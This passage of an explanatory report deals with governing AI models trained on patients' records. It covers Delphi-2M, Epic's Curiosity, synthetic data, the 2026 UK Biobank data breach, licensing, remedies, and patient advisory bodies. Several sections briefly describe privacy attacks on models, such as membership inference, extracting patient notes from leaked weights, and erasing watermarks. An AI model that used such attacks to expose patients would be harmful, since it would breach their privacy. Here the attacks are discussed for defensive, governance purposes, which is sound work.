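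The team published the code and a small set of synthetic histories, but researchers must apply to UK Biobank for the full model. Tom Fitzgerald, one of the model's developers, told Borfitz (2025), in *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk*, that this was meant to protect privacy, although he found it "difficult to imagine" anyone identifying participants. The model's small size partly supports his view. It has 2.2 million weights, or about five per participant, while the hospital's language model has about 90,000 per patient. But a small model can still closely fit the records of a few unusual people.

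Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model on 1.9 million people in Denmark, whose records must by law stay in the country. According to DKFZ's *AI model predicts disease risks decades in advance*, they took the trained weights to the data and worked in secure systems there. This is a good template for the partner stage because the records never left Denmark. Accuracy fell only slightly, from an average AUC of 0.69 in a comparable British test to 0.67 in Denmark.

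The restriction on the weights comes from UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*. Researchers must return the weights of any model trained on participants' records, and UK Biobank can then offer them to other approved researchers. Researchers may share a trained model themselves unless it can reproduce participants' records, generate equivalent records (real or synthetic) or otherwise substitute for access to the data. Delphi-2M was built to generate such records, so it appears that researchers may not share it themselves.

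The weak point is that researchers judge their own models. A developer who wants colleagues to use a model has an incentive to conclude that it can't reproduce anyone's data, and may not know how to test whether it can.

Epic, a US company that makes software for hospital records, hosts its model instead. The model, Curiosity, simulates what may happen to a patient next. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes it under its earlier name, Comet. It was trained on the de-identified records of more than 300 million patients in Cosmos, a database that Epic's customers contribute to. Epic said in *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights* that researchers at participating organisations would be able to use the model in a virtual lab from February 2026.

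To use Cosmos, a researcher must belong to a participating organisation and have its approval, according to Epic's *About Cosmos*. Nobody can buy access. Staff at UC Davis Health, one of the participating organisations, can't export individual records, and Epic manually reviews any summary files or images before they leave, according to the organisation's guide, *Epic Cosmos*. Its researchers must also complete training that costs about $800.

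Epic (2026) emphasises that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information, but removing identifiers doesn't prevent membership inference, so the limits on users and exports still matter. Epic also plans to evaluate Curiosity case by case before it enters daily use. The stated purpose is to check that it performs well enough for each task, and a model that passes on accuracy could still leak information about its training data.

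### A public version trained on synthetic data

Delphi-2M can also produce training data for a second model. At each step, it estimates a rate λ for every disease and draws a random waiting time

*t* = −ln(*u*)/λ

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the rate for asthma is 0.02 a year and *u* is 0.5, asthma would arrive after about 35 years. The disease with the shortest waiting time comes next, and the process repeats until the simulated person dies or reaches a maximum age.

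Shmatko and colleagues generated 400,000 histories in this way and trained a new model on them alone. Its average AUC on real people was 0.74, three percentage points below the original's. This helps anyone who wants to publish a useful substitute, but it also means that users could copy most of a model's ability from its answers alone if the host let them collect unlimited histories. With a limit of 100 histories a day, one user would need about 11 years to collect 400,000.

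Releasing the second model can't be riskier than releasing the first one's weights, since anyone with those weights could generate the histories and train the second model themselves. How much safer it is depends on what the histories contain. If the first model has overfitted, it may generate unusually many histories close to one real patient's, which lets an attacker infer that the patient was in the training data. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) describes this attack but concludes that models of clinical measurements trained on moderate amounts of data preserve privacy.

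Shmatko and colleagues found that the histories Delphi-2M generated were no closer to its training data than the histories of people outside that data were. This is reasonable evidence against widespread copying. A membership attack on each participant would be a stricter test, because an overall comparison could miss a few exposed people. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) warns that the usual test of individual records may not suit synthetic genomes, so these may need tests of their own.

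Differential privacy would give firmer protection. If developers train the first model with a guarantee of ε = 1, the same guarantee covers its synthetic data and any model trained only on that data, because no further step uses the real records. Without such a guarantee, making the data synthetic sets no limit on what it reveals about those records.

One public model already relies on Delphi-2M's synthetic data. Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, trained a version on 7,144 synthetic patients and put it on a public website. It runs in the visitor's browser, so people can enter their diagnoses without sending them anywhere. A hosted service would have to receive those diagnoses, but it would protect the people in the training data. Running the model in the browser gives up logs, query limits and the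 ability to recall copies, so it is acceptable only if the model has no sensitive information to leak.

Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that their version is less accurate than the original, and the notes accompanying Shmatko and colleagues' code recommend using the synthetic data only to test software. An earlier version of those notes, stored by January 2025, did not include this recommendation.

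The hospital could do something similar by having its language model write synthetic discharge notes and training a public model on them. Unlike weights, the notes are text that software can search before release. The hospital could delete every note that shares a long passage with a real one and have staff read a sample of the rest. It would still need to test the public model by attacking it, since a reworded note can describe a recognisable patient. The synthetic notes would probably also carry over any pattern that stigmatises the small community nearby.

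## Enforcing the terms after access is granted

After an access committee approves an applicant, most of the protection comes from a contract, and the data holder has to notice any breach. UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, has relied on such contracts since 2012. Its participants' records were used to train Delphi-2M. A committee of its board investigated the April 2026 listings on Xianyu, and UK Biobank (2026) published the findings in June.

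### Twelve years of downloads

UK Biobank checked applicants fairly thoroughly. An institution needed a track record in health research and could not operate from a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff checked each researcher's background, and every project needed a health-related purpose in the public interest. The institution then signed UK Biobank's non-negotiable data use agreement, called the Material Transfer Agreement. Its researchers could keep a de-identified copy of the data on their own computers for the length of the project, usually three years. They had to keep the copy secure, share it only within the project and delete it when the project ended.

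At first UK Biobank gave researchers only the data they needed to answer a stated question. In 2016 and 2017 its access committee began to allow exploratory projects, which received broader datasets, and applications from abroad rose substantially. By mid-2024 UK Biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects, and about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data.

UK Biobank's supervision depended heavily on self-reporting by institutions. Each year they declared that they were complying with the agreement and that everyone with access was registered. UK Biobank's staff also compared each project's publications with its approved plan and checked whether the authors were registered. These checks could catch a team that published on an unapproved topic, but not a person who copied the data and published nothing.

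Deletion was even harder to enforce. According to UK Biobank, about 700 institutions with expired agreements had not confirmed that they had deleted the data. Some may have deleted the files and ignored the reminders. Institutions that did confirm deletion may still have a copy on a forgotten drive, and nobody can prove that no copy exists. The agreement gives UK Biobank the right to audit institutions, and the committee recommended that it do so where the risk is highest.

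### A platform without an output check

In 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all approved researchers, because whole genomes took up too much space to download. They could analyse data there or keep downloading everything except the genome sequences. In May 2024 UK Biobank decided to move nearly all work to the platform, and by the end of August it had marked its own data files there as non-downloadable. About 3,000 projects could keep the copies they already had until their contracts ended. About 200 institutions still have exemptions that let them download data.

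The block covered only the files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. Somebody could therefore open a protected table, change it slightly, save it under a new name and download it as a result. The rules forbade this, and UK Biobank made all users take a training course. But although the platform had most parts of a trusted research environment, it lacked an airlock, so nobody inspected files before they left.

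Some users warned UK Biobank early on that "a nefarious user could trivially export data" from the platform, according to a letter quoted by medConfidential (2025), a British group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records. In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had output checks. They evidently understood the risk, yet the health data already there stayed available without such checks.

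Cost partly explains the delay. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would need 80 or more full-time staff, so it decided to develop an automated system. Work on the specification began in March 2025 and the tender opened in February 2026. In June 2026 the committee expected the system to be complete in the first half of 2027. UK Biobank could have started with spot checks on a random sample of files, which would have needed far fewer people and given users some reason to fear being caught.

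### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that participants' data were for sale on Xianyu, which belongs to the Alibaba group. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary results that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, the government minister Ian Murray (2026) said that at least one of the three appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

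UK Biobank's staff posed as buyers, obtained screenshots from the first seller and matched them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader told them that a postgraduate researcher who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login to export the data. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where the project's leader said a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

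UK Biobank has not explained the remaining listing. The listing included a screenshot with participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when that hospital obtained a dataset from the seller, the data matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, and said it might reconsider the bans once it had finished investigating.

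Much of this comes from the institutions, which have an interest in blaming one unregistered person. The committee warned that UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify it. If the accounts are true, better background checks would not have helped in the two cases involving borrowed logins, because the people who took the data never applied for access. UK Biobank has added a second login step to the platform, but a registered researcher who is willing to share a password may also help someone complete that step.

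Monitoring did not work either. UK Biobank was already paying a company to search the internet and the dark web, and the platform's operator looked for unusual downloads after they had happened, but none of UK Biobank's controls detected the listings. An independent expert appointed by the committee concluded that UK Biobank might not have found out about the listings without the email.

Once it knew, UK Biobank assembled a response team within two hours, and it notified the data protection regulator on 17 April. But the full board did not hear until 21 April, a week after the email, and the committee criticised this delay. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and told 28,582 researchers by email. Analyses stopped partway through, and users complained that thesis deadlines were threatened and funded projects were running late.

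Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. This is somewhat reassuring, but sellers on Xianyu have to deliver files through another channel, such as a cloud drive, and could have arranged payment outside Xianyu too. At least one seller delivered participants' records to UK Biobank's own contractor.

### Harm and withdrawals

UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that participant's active help. The records for sale contained no names, addresses or exact dates of birth. Taking this into account, the committee judged that UK Biobank had contained the incident quickly.

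As with membership inference, an absence of reports is weak evidence. Suppose a man knows his colleague's age, the year she broke her hip and one other illness she has had. If only one woman in the table fits, he can read the rest of her diagnoses, and he has no reason to tell anyone. The committee found a lack of hard evidence on this risk and recommended commissioning research that accounts for rare diseases, participants' social media posts and the abilities of the latest AI models.

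Few participants withdrew. By 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, which is about one in 2,700 of the 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact. Nine had changed their minds, and the rest were undecided or had not yet replied. Earlier press reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, and reports about insurance companies had led to 31.

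These numbers are a poor measure of how many people lost trust in UK Biobank. A participant may be angry and still want to help medical research, or may see no point in leaving because withdrawing can't retrieve a stolen copy. UK Biobank found that participants were mainly dissatisfied with when they were told. Many learned of the breach from the news on 23 April, but the emails went out between 28 April and 1 May, and the last letters on 7 May. The tone of participants' replies improved after UK Biobank wrote to them directly.

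### Data on GitHub

The Xianyu sellers broke the rules deliberately, but many leaks are accidents. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some uploaded participants' data along with it to GitHub, a code-sharing website. According to Digital Health, UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026, the month before the listings, that researchers had unintentionally put data online dozens of times. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* reports more than 500 exposures. The two figures may differ because one counts incidents and the other counts files or repositories.

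UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* gave researchers until the end of April 2026 to check everything they had already published and to register their accounts on such sites. They must run new files through a checking tool before posting them. UK Biobank searches GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites every day. One program scans each file's whole history for patterns such as participant codes, and AI agents then read suspicious repositories to judge whether they expose real data. If a researcher doesn't remove the data, UK Biobank can send the website a legal takedown notice. It can also ban the researcher permanently or take the institution to court.

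medConfidential's main complaint about the June review is that it left these exposures out. The review did discuss careless posting and recommended removing the downloaded copies that make it possible, but it neither counted the cases nor investigated them. medConfidential also objects that the committee's interviews consisted of nine people in one day, seven of them executives, and that UK Biobank's own chief lawyer served as its secretary. These are fair reasons to doubt how much the committee could learn about the organisation's culture, though they don't undermine the facts it published, many of which reflect badly on UK Biobank.

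Another of medConfidential's objections concerns the cause of the breach. In the Five Safes, a safe setting officially means a secure laboratory that prevents misuse, but UK Biobank described its own as a contract with strict security requirements. It therefore treated a promise as a physical or technical barrier. A month before the breach, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had complained that "safeguards promised in theory are undermined in practice".

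### Why vetting fails at scale

Even very good vetting would probably have failed with this many copies. Suppose each of 4,000 projects has a 0.1% chance of a breach, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

or about 98%, and the expected number of breaches is four. To bring the chance of any breach down to 5%, UK Biobank would have to reduce the risk from each project to about one in 78,000. No interview or background check is likely to be that good. Reducing the number of copies is more practical: with 100 projects at the original 0.1%, the chance of a breach falls to about 10%.

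The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the GitHub exposures suggest that the real risk was higher. If 500 exposures came from just 100 of the 4,000 projects, then 2.5% of projects leaked something. One breach can also expose all 500,000 participants, since a single project's dataset may cover all of them.

Breaches are not fully independent either. A student who learns how to get a table past the platform's block can teach others, and buyers who pay one seller attract more. For the same average number of breaches, this makes it more likely that there will be either none or many at once. A shared platform has a similar effect. It reduces the number of copies, but every user has access to the same gaps. UK Biobank's platform had such a gap, and UK Biobank eventually had to shut out all users.

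### Reopening the platform, and the question of weights

The committee also saw "a reasonable prospect" that somebody could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and asked UK Biobank to speed up its review of the problem. UK Biobank has therefore acknowledged in its own findings that releasing a model's weights might amount to releasing data. Its AI guidance still leaves researchers to judge whether their own models could reproduce participants' records.

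The reopening was supposed to begin in September. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), chief executive Rory Collins told researchers that at first they could not take anything off the platform. Staff would begin manual output checks later in the year, with limited capacity, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Projects would receive an extra six months to make up for the closure. UK Biobank also stopped accepting requests for new exemptions, according to its *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026).

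UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions for re-opening the platform. Outside experts must confirm that it is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each institution must be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletion of old data. UK Biobank is also restricting uploads from untrusted sources.

By mid-September users were still asking when they could regain access. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform met security requirements. Approvals from the government and the health-data bodies were still outstanding. The University of Manchester's notice of 26 November, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), described the dataset as reopening and invited the university's researchers to a December session that would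 cover what they can take off the platform.

Nothing can leave in the first phase, including weights. UK Biobank does not seem to have said whether weights may leave later, and its existing rules suggest different answers. Its *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* lets researchers download only summary results, such as aggregated statistics and graphs, that contain no information about individuals. Few weights files would clearly meet that description. But UK Biobank's guidance on AI lets researchers share some trained models with third parties.

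UK Biobank wants its planned automated checker to detect participants' records in outgoing files, but this won't work for model weights. It would have to attack each model, as some TREs do before release, or follow UK LLC and let no model out. It could also keep models on the platform for other approved researchers to use. UK Biobank already requires researchers to return their weights, so keeping models there would be a natural default while it works out how to test them.

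In its code-sharing policy, UK Biobank also tells researchers to generate synthetic data from published summary statistics or by other methods that need no access to individual records. Read literally, this would stop a team from posting histories generated by Delphi-2M. The rule is simple to apply, but it makes no exception for models trained with strong differential privacy.

### How models lose their terms

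If weights do leave, their conditions can get lost as people build on the model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and of 140,000 software projects on GitHub. It found that in 35.5% of cases where developers put a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

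For example, the hospital might license its language model for research only. A student builds a program around the model and publishes it under a licence that allows commercial use. A company finds the program, reads its licence and starts selling the program to clinics. The student had no right to allow this, but the hospital can't object until it learns about the company. Even then, the hospital might have a weak case, because the company never signed its agreement and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

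The audit measured the loss of licence terms, not harm. Its results may not carry over to gated medical models, because most models on Hugging Face have nothing to do with patients, and researchers who had to apply for a medical model may read its terms more carefully. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype tool that could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found in applications. A hospital could use such a tool to find careless developers, but not people who use the model privately.

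A deliberate leak removes all the terms at once. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but the weights kept circulating. Meta had not trained LLaMA on patients' records, so it mainly lost control over how the model was used. If the hospital's language model leaked the same way, anyone could try to extract patients' notes from it.

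Researchers can also expose data by entering it into somebody else's model. In 2023 PhysioNet warned its users that sending its credentialed records to an online service such as ChatGPT would break their agreement, because doing so shares the records with a third party. It pointed them to cloud services that they could configure so that the provider's staff would not review the data. UK Biobank also forbids researchers from entering participants' records into publicly available generative models.

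Researchers can easily commit this kind of breach without meaning harm. A doctoral student may paste 50 patients' rows into an outside model to ask why a table won't load. UK Biobank's daily searches would not find the breach, since the rows never appear on a public page. Giving researchers a capable model inside the secure environment would probably prevent more of these breaches than another warning, because the student could still get help with the table.

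Taking a dataset down doesn't stop people from using it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had been withdrawn by their makers in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of about 100,000 people that Microsoft had gathered from the web, and DukeMTMC contained camera footage of people on a university campus. Researchers kept using both, through surviving copies and new datasets derived from them.

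When a participant leaves UK Biobank, projects can delete the person's record from their copies of the data. But the models they have already trained would keep what they learned from that record, and so might any models that others had built from those.

### What remedies can do after a copy escapes

A data holder can enforce its terms in several ways, but most of them work on people it can identify and are much less effective once a copy has passed to strangers.

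| Remedy | What it can do to a known recipient | What it can do about an escaped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Cut off future data and hosted access | Nothing |
| Audit | Find copies on the systems the auditor may inspect | Nothing, unless it leads to the next holder |
| Deletion order | Require the recipient to destroy data and models | Reach only holders whom a court or regulator can find |
| Watermark | Discourage leaks by making them traceable | Suggest whose copy leaked |
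| Continuous oversight | Catch suspicious exports and overdue deletions | Find public copies early and have websites remove them |

Bans are most useful when the recipient wants something more from the data holder. UK Biobank is using this leverage as it reopens by requiring institutions to show that they have deleted the data from finished projects before their researchers can return. Many will presumably now answer the reminders they had ignored. UK Biobank still needs audits, however, because an institution that no longer needs its data has less reason to answer, and one that badly wants to return has an incentive to confirm deletion without checking carefully.

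A ban can also punish people who did nothing wrong. UK Biobank banned whole hospitals over the listings, including one where it could not establish how the data had got out. Such bans give hospitals a strong reason to stop staff from sharing logins, but they also give an honest project leader a reason to keep quiet about a leak nobody else has noticed. A lighter penalty for institutions that promptly report their own breaches would reduce that temptation.

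Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected information from children without their parents' permission. The settlement required the company to delete the data, destroy any algorithms developed from it and pay $1.5 million. This is a useful precedent for the hospital's patients because the FTC treated the trained model as part of the wrong. But WW was a known company subject to US law, and a similar order would achieve little against an anonymous person with a copy of the hospital's weights.

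Criminal law has the same limits. According to UK Biobank, the British data protection regulator is investigating whether a third party committed an offence in connection with the listings. medConfidential notes that the offence applies only to personal data, which suggests that the regulator takes seriously the possibility that de-identified records are personal. Even so, British investigators would find it hard to prosecute a temporary employee of a hospital in China.

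Watermarks can help with tracing. UK Biobank gave each project its own participant codes, which worked in a similar way, and its staff could tell from a screenshot alone which project had received the data. However, the codes identified a project, not a person, and in the Chao-Yang case the evidence pointed to two projects. The codes are also easy to remove if the seller knows about them.

The hospital could train each partner's copy of a model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, then ask a leaked copy the same question to identify which partner it came from. A determined thief may be able to erase this mark. Lukas and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, tested a range of watermarking methods for image classifiers and found none that was robust in practice. The mark is therefore more useful against a careless partner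 than a skilled thief. The question and answer must also be unrelated to any real patient, or the hospital would be deliberately training the model to memorise someone's record.

Continuous oversight helps most in the first hours after a public leak, because UK Biobank can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. If ten people a day download an exposed file, finding it within a day leaves about ten copies, while finding it after a month leaves about 300. Searches like UK Biobank's work less well for model weights, which contain no participant codes to look for. The AI agents might find a model whose description mentions UK Biobank, but a thief can leave that out.

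If the hospital had added notes about invented patients to its training data to test for leakage, it could also use them to look for unauthorised copies of its model. A public model that reproduced those notes would almost certainly derive from the hospital's. This works only if the model memorised the notes and later training did not erase them, and the hospital would need some idea of which models to test.

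In April 2026, after the news broke, a second anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank about a Chinese training company, MUMDATA. The email led staff to trace a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to another approved project. A hospital can easily encourage such reports by publishing an address for them and promising not to reveal who sent them. It could also change its data use agreement so that a researcher who finds a leak while testing the model in good faith can report it without admitting to a breach.

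## Advisory participation: panels, juries and consulted professions

Contracts, audits and bans enforce decisions already made about a model. Most arrangements that involve patients in those decisions are advisory, meaning that a hospital or health service listens to patients, the public or doctors and then decides for itself.

### From being informed to deciding

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay on American urban programmes, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, officials only pretend to involve people. The next three are informing, consulting and placation, all of which Arnstein called tokenism. Placation gives citizens a few seats on a board that can outvote them. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people real power over the outcome.

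For a model trained on patients' records, it is enough to ask whether patients hear about a decision, advise on it or make it. The table shows what each role could mean for the hospital's language model.

| Decision | What patients could hear | What patients could advise | What patients could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model will draft discharge summaries | Rule out any use by insurers | Whether training may start |
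| Data | Which notes the hospital will use | Leave out notes about suicide attempts | Which kinds of notes to exclude |
| Tests | How the model did against attacks | Check the drafts for stigma about local groups | What result counts as a pass |
| Gate | Who has access | Turn down a particular company | Whether an applicant gets access |
| Withdrawal | What happens to the model when a patient leaves | When to retrain it | When to switch it off |

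Advice about purpose and data is much less useful after training. If a panel asks a hospital to leave out notes about suicide attempts after the model has been trained on them, the hospital has to train a new model or refuse. Switching the model off works only while the hospital holds the only copy.

Informing people helps only if the information is accurate. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* recounts, partly from BBC reports, how a Scottish government survey asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about subjects such as bullying, family and sexual experiences. The form promised pupils that nobody would share their answers. A different website said that researchers might receive individual answers, and a charity set up by the government later advertised the data to researchers. After an outcry, the government and researchers deleted the data.

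### A standing panel

A standing panel advises the same organisation for months or years, so its members can learn how a project works and check whether anyone followed their earlier advice. UK Biobank has a Participant Advisory Group of volunteers who gave it their data. The Adolescent Health Study, a British project that aims to follow 100,000 young people for at least ten years, is setting up its panel before it recruits any participants. Its *YPAG Recruitment Information Pack* (2026) describes a group of up to 12 young people who will meet the researchers regularly and help them decide what the study should "look and feel like".

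The timing is good, because the group could still influence what participants are told about AI before anyone signs up. Its remit is less promising, because how a study looks and feels might include the wording of a consent form but doesn't obviously include who may train a model on the answers.

Small panels can also easily miss the people with most at stake. Suppose the hospital picks 12 of its 100,000 patients at random, and 3,000 of the patients belong to the small community nearby. The chance that the panel includes nobody from that community is

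0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

or about 69%. Reserving a seat would solve this, although one person can't speak for 3,000. In practice panels aren't random anyway, since they attract people with free time and an interest in research.

Workshops can reach people who would never join a panel. Our Future Health (2026), a large British health study, held a series of them to ask young people what they thought of its programme and whether under-18s should be able to join. More than a dozen 16- and 17-year-olds came to the one in Hackney, London. A workshop like this is cheap and open to newcomers, but participants have no regular way to find out what happened to their advice.

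### Lay members on an access committee

Lay members of an access committee see individual applications, which gives them more influence over access decisions than a general panel has. In England, an Advisory Group for Data advises on requests to use national health records. The minutes of its 5 June 2025 meeting (NHS England, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2025) list six independent members: a chair, two lay advisers, and specialists in ethics, information governance and statistics. NHS England staff are also members. A meeting needs at least five members, three of them independent, but the rule quoted in the minutes doesn't require a lay adviser to be present.

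The group raised practical questions that day. A Leeds hospital wanted data on patients who had received a new heart valve. It had not sought ethical review or involved patients because an internal form classed the work as "service evaluation", although its application described the work as research. The group withheld its support until someone settled whether the work was research, which would require both ethical review and patient involvement. For a study of deaths among former footballers, the group suggested that NHS England first match the records itself and send the researchers only statistics about the matching.

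Such advice can have an effect if applicants have to return repeatedly. The group had discussed Our Future Health's application at 12 earlier meetings, and this time it noted that the study had dealt with most of its latest points. But NHS England makes the decision. In two other cases, the official responsible for information risk had approved changes before the group discussed them. One change let a research service run by the medicines regulator pass NHS England's data to third parties for clinical trials. The group supported both changes, but if it had objected, it could only have asked the official to reverse an approval.

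### A citizens' jury

A citizens' jury is a group of people chosen to resemble the wider population. They hear expert witnesses for several days and then vote on a set question. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and a health research centre in Manchester organised two five-day juries on AI, each with 18 members. Van der Veer and colleagues published the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

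The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, where the more accurate systems gave poorer explanations. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. The ICO drew on the juries for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, published with the Alan Turing Institute. In keeping with the verdict, the guidance recommends that organisations fit their explanations to the setting, but it does not excuse health services from explaining their systems.

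A jury is better than a panel at showing what ordinary people think once they understand an issue, but worse at supervising a model, because the jurors disband and the organisers choose the question. For example, a jury asked to choose between accuracy and explanation may never discuss whose records trained the system.

Three more juries, in 2021, did consider the use of records. They examined health-data projects that the authorities had introduced or expanded during the pandemic, and gave the strongest support to OpenSAFELY, a platform on which researchers analyse family doctors' records without browsing individual patients' histories. The government has since told practices to make data available to it for research beyond Covid. According to Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said that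 its committee for family doctors fully supported the platform. The juries may have had little to do with this, but the committee's support shows that family doctors don't oppose every new use of data collected in the pandemic.

### Foresight

*Foresight* (2022) describes the first version of the Foresight model, which was trained on records from two London hospital trusts and an American intensive-care dataset. One of the trusts provides mental health care. Service users managed the governance of its records, and an oversight committee approved access. According to NHS England, the national version was trained on more than 10 billion events in the records of 57 million people, dating from November 2018 to December 2023.

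Its approval took a different route. Under a 2020 agreement, NHS England let a consortium of researchers use its data for work on Covid. A data science centre within HDR UK, the national health-data institute, ran the consortium and had its own board for approving projects. NIHR UCLH BRC said in the launch announcement that members of the public continued to help approve and shape the research.

The project's stated purpose was Covid research. The lay summary in its public register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, discusses the need to find vulnerable people during the pandemic so they could get vaccines first. But The Independent reported that the lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, told the press the team was also testing whether the model could predict the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. A researcher could defend this as a way to measure how well a Covid model generalises, but a family doctor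 who had shared records for an emergency could reasonably see it as a different project.

The doctors had a legal interest as well as an ethical one. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is the data controller for its patients' records, and its partners decide what to share and are legally responsible for it. In June 2025, after the project was publicised, the joint IT committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England agreed to pause while its own data protection officer carried out a review.

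NHS England also defended the project. It pointed to the project's secure environment and told Digital Health that a GP advisory group, which includes members from both doctors' organisations, had reviewed the agreement with the consortium.

medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), offers a way to reconcile this reply with the doctors' surprise. It cites official minutes showing that the GP advisory group discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no sign of it in the group's minutes. So the doctors' representatives had probably reviewed the agreement without hearing about the model. Their review covered Covid research in an emergency, and NHS England let the consortium rely on it for a generative model three years later.

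The Advisory Group for Data doesn't seem to have given advice on Foresight either. At its meeting on 5 June, it received an update on the pause under "any other business". NHS England told it that the consortium could not start any new projects under the agreement, and that the last few projects awaiting approval would come to the group for advice. medConfidential says the group initially declined to support most of these, even though the consortium's own board had approved them. If so, the board applied a looser standard than the independent advisers.

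The outcome of the ICO's inquiries is hard to establish. medConfidential says the ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and that the complaint then no longer had a basis. medConfidential campaigned against the project, so its account needs checking, but there is little evidence to check it against. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when somebody requested it.

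In August 2026 the researchers published a paper about the national model. By the time of the pause, according to a passage that medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and measured how well these predicted Covid outcomes. They had not yet asked to take the summary results out of the secure environment. The project remained paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says nobody had submitted it for approval.

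### What late consultation cost

By the time the doctors objected, the researchers had already chosen the purpose, gathered the data and trained the model. It was too late for the committee to suggest a narrower dataset or a clearer limit on what the model should predict, so it could only ask NHS England to stop.

Consulting the doctors earlier would have taken little time compared with the pause, which had lasted 14 months when the paper came out. The consortium's own approvals took about a month on average, according to a document that medConfidential quotes, and a review by the doctors might have taken another month or two. This one case can't show whether the doctors would have agreed. If they had refused, asking early would have saved the researchers time but not given them a model.

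Members of the public had helped to approve Foresight, but they couldn't speak for the practices that were legally responsible for the records. Doctors can't simply speak for patients either. They depend on patients' trust, which gives them a good reason to guard the records, but they also have an interest in keeping control of them. One family doctor commenting under Pulse's report accused the BMA of protecting a monopoly.

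Patients themselves could opt out only to a limited extent. ZME Science reports that the project excluded people who had declined to share their family doctor's records, but this opt-out did not cover other sources such as hospital visits and vaccinations. Opting out later would not undo the training, though NHS England could still delete the whole model.

The same doctors' committee soon complained about consultation again, this time over the health department's plan to open the pandemic data to research beyond Covid. The plan covered patients who had agreed to share their records with studies such as UK Biobank. The committee said that it had not been properly consulted, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The department said that it had consulted doctors' representatives for 18 months and shown them a draft in April 2025.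 The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information, was satisfied with the studies' consent processes.

The health secretary issued the instruction in February 2026. NHS England must now share the data for wider health research if certain conditions are met, according to its *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026). This probably wouldn't cover Foresight, because most of the 57 million people never agreed to take part in a study. The dispute also shows that early contact doesn't guarantee agreement. Unless the two sides settle beforehand what counts as consultation, they can disagree about whether 18 months of meetings qualified.

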